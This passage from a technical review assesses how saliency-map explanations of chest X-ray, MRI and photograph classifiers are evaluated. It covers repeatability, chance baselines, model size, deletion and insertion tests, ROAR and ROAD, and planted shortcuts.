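If a hospital retrains its classifier and the new version is as accurate as the old one but highlights a different area on the same patient's heat map, a doctor has reason to wonder which map to believe. Arun and colleagues tested how consistent heat maps are between models by comparing maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks (repeatability) and maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 (reproducibility).

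XRAI was the most consistent method on both datasets. On pneumothorax, its repeatability was 0.643 and its reproducibility 0.487, while SmoothGrad's repeatability was only 0.176. On pneumonia, XRAI's repeatability was 0.836 and its reproducibility 0.754. Two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.976 on pneumothorax, and two RetinaNets scored 0.802 on pneumonia. The U-Net score is a very high standard, perhaps partly because most of the U-Net's output is blank, and two blank patches have an SSIM of 1 even though they contain no information about where the disease is.

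The pass mark of 0.5 is simply the midpoint of the scale, and the randomisation test results show why that is a problem.

| Pair of XRAI maps | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same image, trained and random network | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Same image, two trained InceptionV3 networks | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Same image, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Random pairs of maps, one trained network | 0.631 | 0.646 |

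On pneumothorax, XRAI's repeatability of 0.643 counts as a pass, but random pairs of its maps are almost as similar. A trained network's map was also more similar to a random network's map than to another trained network's. The pneumonia result is more convincing because maps from two trained networks are much more alike than random pairs. A better pass mark would be the similarity of random pairs, which the researchers had already calculated for each method.

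High repeatability is also useless without sensitivity to the parameters. The average mask is the same for every network, so it would score a perfect 1 for repeatability and reproducibility. Only the weight-randomisation test would show that it does not depend on the parameters.

The next table shows where each method met the easier pass marks.

| Method | Localisation | Weight randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
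|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
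| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

No method passed all four tests on either dataset. Three failed only one test on pneumonia. XRAI failed weight randomisation, and Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM failed localisation. The only success against the localisation networks was XRAI's repeatability on pneumonia.

#### Two good classifiers may use different evidence

Saliency maps can be faithful and still have low repeatability, because equally accurate networks may rely on different features. One network may recognise a collapsed lung by its edge and another by the drainage tube, so faithful maps of the two should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, but call agreement an ideal trait. Implementation invariance does not require agreement here either, because separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function.

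CheXlocalize provides weak evidence that some of the variation is noise. Saporta and colleagues averaged the predictions and maps of many trained versions of a network and compared the result with the best single version for each condition. The averaged map overlapped better with the radiologists' outlines on all ten conditions, which would be surprising if every difference between the individual maps reflected a real difference in evidence. This isn't proof, because the averaged classifier is also a different classifier.

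Low repeatability matters to a hospital whether or not the maps are accurate. Doctors should not rely on inaccurate maps. If the maps are accurate, retraining has changed which image features the classifier uses, and someone should check that the new features make medical sense. Researchers can tell these cases apart by altering the images to find out what each network depends on.

### Maps that pass and still miss errors

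Doctors may hope to recognize a wrong diagnosis by a strange-looking saliency map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They trained both on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions.

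Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test on both networks. For DenseNet-121, randomising the final layer cut the correlation between the new and original maps to 0.030. Localisation was still poor. On CheXlocalize images, the peak of the map fell on the abnormality 58 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38 per cent for the transformer, compared with 89 per cent for radiologists.

To see whether maps could reveal errors, the researchers measured how strongly each one concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how often a correct positive finding had a more concentrated map than a false alarm, where 50 per cent is chance. For DenseNet-121 at the original hospital, the figure was 48 per cent. The classifier's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the decision threshold, did better at 65 per cent. In Hanoi the map was more useful, at 62 per cent, but confidence reached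 69 per cent. Adding the map to a confidence-based warning system tuned at the original hospital never meaningfully improved it.

In Hanoi, 57 per cent of DenseNet-121's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with maps most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50 per cent. Concentration is a crude measure, since a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the correct one. A radiologist might notice that mistake, so the maps could still help human readers.

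## Comparisons across model size: explanations from small and large classifiers

A benchmark of one or two networks cannot show whether saliency maps get better or worse as classifiers get larger. A deeper network might learn features closer to the ones doctors recognise, so its maps would match the marked regions better. Its extra layers might instead add noise to the gradients and make the maps harder to read.

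Cedro and Chlebus (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, expected larger networks to be more accurate but harder to explain. They trained four ResNets, with 18 to 101 layers, on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people. Accuracy fell with size, from 98.4 per cent for ResNet-18 to 95.9 per cent for ResNet-101. In 11 of 12 tests, the networks did not differ significantly in how well their explanation maps matched the marked regions. But they trained each network only once, so chance variation between training runs could have hidden or created a difference.

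### Eleven classifiers and three sets of images

In their larger 2026 study, Cedro and Chlebus trained every classifier three times from different random seeds. Seven of the eleven started from random parameters: four ResNets with 11.2 to 42.5 million parameters and three DenseNets with 6.9 to 18.1 million. The other four started from parameters set by earlier training (pretraining). They were a second ResNet-50 (pretrained on over a million photographs), a second DenseNet-121 (224,316 chest X-rays) and two vision transformers (more than 14 million images). The larger transformer, ViT-L/16, has 44 times as many parameters as DenseNet-121.

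Besides the COVID-19 and collapsed-lung X-rays, the study used 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs, in which the animal covers 29.7 per cent of the image on average. Almost every classifier was close to perfect on the COVID-19 images and the photographs. On the collapsed-lung images, ResNet-18 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.80 for ViT-L/16, which took ten times as long to train.

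The researchers made maps of 200 test images for each training run, or 600 per classifier on each dataset. They used the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and feature permutation. GradientSHAP is similar to Integrated Gradients but averages gradients at random points between a randomly chosen baseline and a noisy copy of the image. Feature permutation divides the image into 196 square patches, swaps each patch with the patch in the same position in other images, and records how much the result changes.

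### Relevance Rank Accuracy and Dual-Polarity Precision

Both of the study's measures compare a map with a mask, the region an expert has marked. Relevance Rank Accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.

Dual-Polarity Precision, which Cedro and Chlebus introduced, also uses negative scores, which mark evidence against the diagnosis. It is the average of two fractions:

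DPP = ½ × (positive total inside the mask / all positive + negative total outside the mask / all negative)

The grid below is a map of a 16-pixel image, with the four mask pixels in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **6** | **4** | 0 | 5 |
| Row 2 | **2** | **−1** | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four highest values are 6, 5, 4 and 2. Three of them are inside the mask, so the Relevance Rank Accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75. The positive values add up to 12 inside the mask and 8 outside, so the share inside is 12/20 = 0.6. Ignoring the sign, the negative values add up to 4 outside and 1 inside, so the share outside is 4/5 = 0.8. The Dual-Polarity Precision is the average of these two shares, 0.7.

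Grad-CAM removes negative values. If it did so here, the second fraction would be 0 and the Dual-Polarity Precision would fall to 0.3, even though the positive values had not changed. A map without negative values can score at most 0.5, so Grad-CAM's scores are not comparable with those of the other methods.

### Chance baselines

Cedro and Chlebus give no chance baseline for Relevance Rank Accuracy. For Dual-Polarity Precision, they give a baseline of 0.5 for maps with both positive and negative values and 0 for maps with only positive values. The baselines below were calculated for this report from the average mask sizes in their paper, assuming that only images with a mask were scored.

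If a map ranks pixels at random, the fraction of its top K pixels inside the mask is, on average, the mask's share of the image. This share is 4/16 = 0.25 in the 16-pixel example, and 0.181, 0.297 and 0.014 for the three datasets.

A random map with only positive values places a share of its total inside the mask equal to the mask's share of the image. Its second fraction is 0, so its Dual-Polarity Precision is half that share, or about 0.09 for the COVID-19 images, 0.15 for the photographs and 0.007 for the collapsed-lung images. A score of 0 would mean that the map placed nothing inside the mask, which is worse than chance.

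For random maps with both positive and negative values, 0.5 is correct. If the mask covers a share m of the image, the two fractions are m and 1 − m, which always average 0.5. But a map can also score 0.5 without being random. Suppose the four mask pixels have the values 3, 3, −3 and −3 and every other pixel is 0. All the nonzero values are inside the mask, but the fractions are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5. Dual-Polarity Precision therefore cannot detect that a map concentrates on the right region if positive and negative values are mixed there, as they often are in noisy gradient maps.

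### How close the scores are to chance

The table shows the range of Relevance Rank Accuracy over all eleven classifiers.

| Map | COVID-19 | Cats and dogs | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.201–0.235 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.018–0.032 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.198–0.233 | 0.325–0.356 | 0.016–0.031 |
| Input gradient | 0.247–0.296 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.014–0.033 |
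| Grad-CAM | 0.195–0.349 | 0.313–0.458 | 0.009–0.024 |
| Feature permutation | 0.258–0.377 | 0.293–0.372 | 0.009–0.022 |

On the collapsed-lung images, all 55 scores are within 0.02 of chance. The best score is more than twice chance, but for an average mask of 709 pixels, that means finding about 23 pixels instead of 10. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the classifiers may be relying on something outside the marked regions, but inaccurate maps of classifiers that do use those regions would give the same scores.

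Explanations can score higher when the network must use a known object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which introduced Relevance Rank Accuracy, tested explanations of answers to questions about objects in synthetic images. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.53 in those tests, and the best method shown, layer-wise relevance propagation, averaged 0.72.

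The COVID-19 scores are further above chance, but the maps may not have located the disease. In the 2024 study, the masks for healthy patients covered the whole lungs. The 2026 collection has the same number of images, 4,369, and its 3,812 masks outnumber the 2,913 infected patients in the 2024 study, so some masks probably outline healthy lungs too. If so, a map that highlighted every patient's lungs would score above chance.

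Dual-Polarity Precision is even less informative. The study reports 99 of these scores for Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and the input gradient, and all are within 0.005 of 0.5. Grad-CAM scored between 0.007 and 0.010 on the collapsed-lung images, where chance is 0.007. On the photographs it scored between 0.155 and 0.225. The paper compares these scores with a baseline of 0, but the corrected baseline is 0.15, only 0.005 below the lowest score.

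### The effect of size

The researchers ran 90 tests comparing sizes within each of the three families (ResNets, DenseNets and transformers), on three datasets, with five methods and two measures. After correction for multiple testing, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest network in the family scored best in only 11. The effects were mostly negligible to small. In the strongest result for the ResNets and DenseNets, size accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

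The largest networks won 11 of 90 tests, which is close to what chance would produce and so is little evidence against large networks. If size had no influence on which network came first, the largest would win a quarter of the comparisons among four ResNets, a third of those among three DenseNets and half of those between two transformers. For the 42 significant tests, that comes to about 14 wins.

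Many of these differences are also between scores at chance level. Fourteen of the 42, including six of the 11 wins, are in Dual-Polarity Precision for the three gradient methods. With Integrated Gradients on the COVID-19 images, for example, ResNet-101 came first with 0.503, while ResNet-50 scored 0.498. A doctor looking at the maps could not see such a difference, although a test on 600 images per network can detect it.

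Leaving out those scores and all the collapsed-lung results reduces the 42 significant differences to 20 and the 11 wins to four. The four wins are two Grad-CAM results, each counted under both measures. DenseNet-201 did best on the COVID-19 images, and ResNet-101 did best on the photographs. The next table gives Grad-CAM's Relevance Rank Accuracy for the nine architectures, from smallest to largest. The ResNets and DenseNets are the versions without pretraining.

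| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | COVID-19 | Cats and dogs | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.221 | 0.383 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.219 | 0.360 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.229 | 0.373 | 0.017 |
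| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.253 | 0.411 | 0.013 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 0.195 | 0.313 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 0.203 | 0.315 | 0.016 |

The DenseNets on COVID-19 images are the best evidence that size can help. Their scores rose from 0.04 to 0.14 above chance as the network got deeper. But on the photographs, the largest DenseNet scored lowest of the three. The ranking of the ResNets also reversed between the datasets, with the smallest doing best on COVID-19 images and the largest doing best on the photographs.

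These results support the study's main conclusion that larger classifiers do not consistently localise better. They give less support to the idea that explanations from small classifiers are just as good, because where every map is close to chance, no network has good explanations to compare. The 48 tests that found no significant difference do not prove equality either.

The significance tests also make the significant differences look more certain than they are. They treat each of the 600 images as a separate observation, but each architecture had only three training runs per dataset. If one run produced unusual maps, it would affect 200 images at once. Grad-CAM's scores for DenseNet-121 on the COVID-19 images had a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly as large as the gap between DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169.

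### Pretraining and randomisation

Cedro and Chlebus ran 60 more tests to compare the pretrained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with versions trained from random parameters. Thirty showed a significant difference, and the pretrained version did better in half of them. The DenseNet pretrained on X-rays never met the researchers' standard for completed training on the COVID-19 images or the photographs. Without those two comparisons, 16 significant differences remain, eight in favor of each version.

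All eight pretrained wins came from the ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs. On the cat and dog images, its Grad-CAM explanations had a Relevance Rank Accuracy of 0.458, the highest in the study, compared with 0.373 without pretraining. The photographs used for pretraining include many cats and dogs, which may have helped. On the collapsed-lung images, pretraining on other chest X-rays seems to have made the explanations worse. DenseNet-121's input gradient scored 0.033 without this pretraining but 0.014 with it, which is exactly chance, although the two versions classified the images equally well.

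The researchers also ran a version of the weight-randomisation test, but only on the photographs. They replaced the parameters of ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change in each map as 1 minus the absolute value of its correlation with the original, so an unchanged map would score 0.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.788 | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.998 |
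| Integrated Gradients | 0.688 | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.994 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.773 | 0.888 | 0.801 | 0.996 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.619 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.904 |
| Feature permutation | 0.762 | 0.934 | 0.857 | 0.986 |

Four of the five maps changed more for ResNet-101 than for ResNet-18, even though ten layers are a much smaller part of the deeper network. All five changed more for DenseNet-201 than for DenseNet-121, some by very little. The transformers showed no such increase, and four of their five maps changed slightly less in the larger model. Pretraining mattered more than size, raising every score in the table by more than 0.12. A larger change is not always better, because noisy maps also change a lot.

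A second check shuffled the pixels of each photograph and measured the distance between the maps from before and after shuffling. For the input gradient on ResNet-50, pretraining raised this distance from 0.003 to 0.082. Grad-CAM's distance was 0.000 for both transformers. Because the distance depends on a map's scale as well as its pattern, this could mean either that the maps did not depend on the image or that their values were tiny.

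### Convolutional networks and transformers

Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), in *Is our attention misplaced?*, instead compared one network of each type, ResNet-50 and a base-size vision transformer, on chest X-rays and mammograms. They turned each map into a black-and-white mask and counted the share of pixels on which it agreed with the radiologists' annotations. Agreement was higher for the transformer on both sets of images, at 94.72 per cent against 88.07 on X-rays and 96.96 against 94.85 on mammograms. The transformer was also the more accurate classifier.

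These percentages are hard to interpret because agreement on the background counts as much as agreement on the disease. In an image of 100 pixels with a 5-pixel abnormality, a blank map scores 95 per cent. A map that covers the whole abnormality and 10 other pixels scores only 90 per cent. Images of healthy patients have no marked region, so a blank map scores 100 per cent on them.

The paper's accuracy figures imply that about a third of the test X-rays showed disease. A map that highlighted nothing would therefore score higher than the transformer's 94.72 per cent unless the radiologists marked more than about 16 per cent of the average diseased image. The transformer may have agreed more with the radiologists because its maps highlighted less.

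The two networks differed in training and explanation method as well as architecture. Zhu and colleagues trained only a new final layer for ResNet-50 and kept the other parameters from its pretraining on everyday photographs. The transformer first learned to fill in hidden parts of medical images from the same collection, and then trained on the diagnosis. Its maps came from attention rollout, which multiplies the network's attention weights through the layers, while ResNet-50's came from covering parts of the image. Any of these differences could explain the result. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the difference in training but defend it as normal practice for each type of network.

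In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the same eleven explanation methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They used everyday photographs and ten medical datasets, which included CT scans, retinal images and microscope slides but no chest X-rays. For each network, they ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. One measure is how quickly the network regains confidence as an image's pixels are revealed in order of importance. Another is how much the explanation map changes when slight noise is added to the image.

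SmoothGrad ranked best overall on ResNet-50 but eleventh on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked best. Occlusion ranked best on CLIP. Ranks also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank of any method for photographs (2.67) but the worst for CT scans (7.78). A comparison of network sizes could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the explanation method used. The ranks compare methods only within the same network, so they do not show which network has the best maps.

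Kowsar and colleagues say that ViT-Base and CLIP have the same architecture, which would mean that the difference between them comes from training rather than size. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* makes this less clear, because it lists ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches for photographs and a network called MedViT-Base for medical images, while CLIP uses 32-pixel patches.

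The rankings are also uncertain. For CLIP on photographs, the main paper ranks SmoothGrad first, with an average rank of 2.83, but the supplement gives it 5.50 and ranks a variant of Integrated Gradients first. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to a single class, and two of the six measures then gave every method the same score.

### Separating size from everything else

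None of these studies varies only the number of parameters. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 are almost the same size (21.3 and 23.5 million parameters) but differ in depth and in how their layers fit together. On the COVID-19 images, feature permutation scored 0.347 for ResNet-34 and 0.279 for ResNet-50. ResNet-101 has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its score was only slightly higher, at 0.301. The transformers in Cedro and Chlebus's study are the largest networks, but they are also the only ones tested solely with pretraining. Their low Grad-CAM scores could therefore come from their size, architecture or training, or from how the researchers adapted Grad-CAM to them.

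A cleaner experiment would vary only the number of channels in each layer of one architecture. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the weights in a convolutional layer. If researchers trained many copies at each size on the same images, they could compare the effect of size with the variation between copies. They would also need a measure on which the maps score clearly above chance.

Even that experiment would provide little evidence about the largest current models. The classifiers in the 2026 study cover a 44-fold range of sizes, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechNode reports has 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than 9,000 times the size of ViT-L/16, which has 302.8 million. Kimi is also a language model, and overlap with a region on an X-ray doesn't measure how well someone has explained a paragraph of text.

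## Interventions: altered images and planted shortcuts

A saliency map can highlight a collapsed lung even if the classifier didn't use the lung. To find out what a classifier depends on, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes. Some hide parts of the image and check whether the classifier's score falls most when they hide the parts that the map ranks highest. Others plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a fake hospital tag, and check whether an explanation reveals it.

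### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test blanks out the regions of an image one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. The area under the confidence curve summarizes each test, and should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

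Suppose a classifier is 0.9 confident that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and 0.1 confident when the image is blank. The lung edge adds 0.4, a drainage tube adds 0.2, the heart and the ribs add 0.1 each, and the shoulder adds nothing. Map A ranks the five regions in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
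| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the area is 0.2 times the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values. For map A's deletion curve, that is 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.32. Random orders would average 0.50 on both tests, which is the chance baseline.

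The two tests agree here because the contributions are additive, but they can disagree when the image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.9 when the lung edge or the tube is visible, and 0.1 when neither is. A map that ranks the edge first and the tube last gets an insertion area of 0.82, the best possible, because the edge alone restores confidence to 0.9. Its deletion area is also 0.82, the worst possible, because the tube keeps confidence at 0.9 until the last step.

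### Unfamiliar images and retraining

If a classifier's confidence falls when a program covers the heart in an X-ray with a black square, the heart may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified everyday photographs with 76.68 per cent accuracy, which fell to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

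Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. The researchers compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour, train a new network from random parameters, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall faster than it does when the pixels are chosen at random.

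They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed inputs in the worst possible order, with the four useful ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would if the useful inputs had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

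On photographs, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Squaring the noisy maps before averaging them did far better than random choice, and so did taking their variance.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Testing 18 methods at five levels of removal, with five training runs each, takes 450 runs per image collection. It also tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. If the original classifier relied on the drainage tube, a faithful map would highlight the tube, and ROAR would remove it. But the retrained network could learn to use the lung edge and stay just as accurate, so ROAR would score the faithful map poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone, which is why they test several levels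 of removal.

The shape of the blanked area can also give away the answer, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map makes the program blank out the object. A retrained network can still read the answer from the position of the gap, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad mark. Rong and colleagues describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

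I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the correct class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the altered image. The left side is the information that the altered image carries about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known. In the left-or-right example, this term is 0 bits, while the mask alone carries 1 bit. If the gap is plainly visible, the altered image reveals the mask, so the last term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If the filling hides the gap completely, the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0, which correctly matches the first term.

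Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each gap with a blend of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. This makes the mask hard to see and keeps the image closer to a real one. With the leak reduced, they could skip retraining, which saves up to 99 per cent of the computation. The ranking of methods also depended less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

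*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may therefore give it an advantage in both tests that is unrelated to faithfulness.

### Four ways to hide a patch of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the choice of filling matters on medical images. The classifier it studies sorts MRI scans of one breast into no lesion, benign or malignant. One vision transformer processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. Poolpol and colleagues trained it on 792 scans and tested it on 116, of which it classified 57 per cent correctly. It was better at separating malignant scans from the rest, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

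In a transformer, attention weights control how much information each image patch takes from the others. The study tested seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights, while Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine them with gradients. The other two were Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM, which multiplies each value in a channel by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient.

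The researchers hid patches by making them black, white, or as dark as the darkest point in the scan, or by using an attention mask, which stops the rest of the network from reading the patch. The mask needs no replacement value, but a convolutional classifier has no equivalent because its filters need a number at every position.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

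| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest point | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best map beats a random order by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 for the best maps with the attention mask. A team that ran only the black-patch test might conclude that every map is useless. The black value was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. A few such patches probably disrupt the classifier wherever they fall, which would explain why the order hardly matters.

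Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their deletion results support a weaker claim. Although Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, their confidence intervals always overlap, and HiResCAM is the worst of the five methods with all four replacements. The replacement mainly changes how far the methods score from chance. The ranking changes more between deletion and insertion. With the attention mask, Grad-SAM is third on deletion but last on insertion, where it scores 0.525 against 0.505 for a random order. GMAR's results are also uncertain, since the paper gives its deletion area with the attention mask as 0.412 in one place and about 0.445 in another.

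The study's other pitfall is comparing maps that explain different things. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each diagnosis, whereas last-layer attention produces the same map for all of them. Deletion tracks the model's confidence in one diagnosis, which favours maps made for that diagnosis. For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three diagnoses. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, while last-layer attention scored 0.407. Lower is better, so Grad-CAM did better than last-layer attention before averaging and worse after it. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients where the originals discarded negative values, so the loss of class information may not be the only reason for the worse score.

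The classifier's modest accuracy does not invalidate the comparison, because an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model's prediction is wrong. But the study covers only one transformer and 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold for a convolutional X-ray classifier.

### Localisation can improve without faithfulness

The four possible combinations of evidence and map for a collapsed-lung classifier show why a team needs to test localisation and faithfulness separately.

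| Classifier relies on | Map highlights | Localisation | Faithfulness | Hiding the highlighted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed area | Collapsed area | Good | Good | Lowers the score |
| Collapsed area | Drainage tube | Bad | Bad | Changes little |
| Drainage tube | Collapsed area | Good | Bad | Changes little |
| Drainage tube | Drainage tube | Bad | Good | Lowers the score |

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, asked whether training that improves localization also improves faithfulness. They used 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour. They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with an extra penalty called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency.

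The penalty encourages Grad-CAM maps to change with the image, so that flipping a scan from left to right also flips its map. For each scan, the program flips or crops the original map and compares it with the map of the flipped or cropped scan. It penalises the network unless these two maps are more alike than maps of different scans. The total training error is the classification error plus 0.25 times this penalty. The network isn't given the tumour outlines, and the penalty doesn't depend on whether a map highlights the tumour, so a map that always follows a shortcut could satisfy it just as well.

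| Measure | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Peak of map inside tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of map's total inside tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose. Of the three faithfulness scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse and the third did not change. The changes in insertion and deletion were also smaller than the variation between the five groups of patients on which the researchers repeated the experiment. A team that reported only the tumour overlap could have claimed that the penalty makes explanations more trustworthy, which the faithfulness tests do not support.

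The two columns compare different networks as well as different sets of maps, a complication that affects all such studies. If the second network tolerates missing pixels better, its confidence will fall more slowly in a deletion test even if its maps are equally faithful. Comparing each network's maps with a random pixel order on the same network would help separate the two effects. Akter and colleagues also used a single random seed and did not measure whether the maps became more consistent, which is what the penalty rewards.

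A map's overlap with the tumour may not measure its faithfulness on these images. Earlier work cited by Akter and colleagues found that a program can predict the tumour type in this collection from parts of the image outside the tumour, partly because of how people chose the slices. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94 per cent accurate, yet the peak of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13 per cent of the time. These maps may be wrong, or they may correctly show that the networks use the surroundings.

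In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) describe a case of a faithful map with poor localisation. They therefore report deletion and insertion scores alongside localisation, but warn that these tests also feed the model images unlike those it was trained on.

### Planting a known fault

Deletion tests do not establish what the correct map would be, but researchers can get closer to knowing it by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a marker to the training images of one class, so that it predicts the label, and train a classifier on the altered dataset. Once they have confirmed that the classifier uses the marker, they test whether an explanation reveals it.

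The check matters because a network may ignore a marker if the real disease is easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a spurious score for this purpose. For a marker tied to class j, it is

P(prediction is j after adding the marker | prediction was not j before)

If a network classifies 200 hand X-rays as older children, and adding a tag changes 180 of these answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 180/200 = 0.9. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every marker and class.

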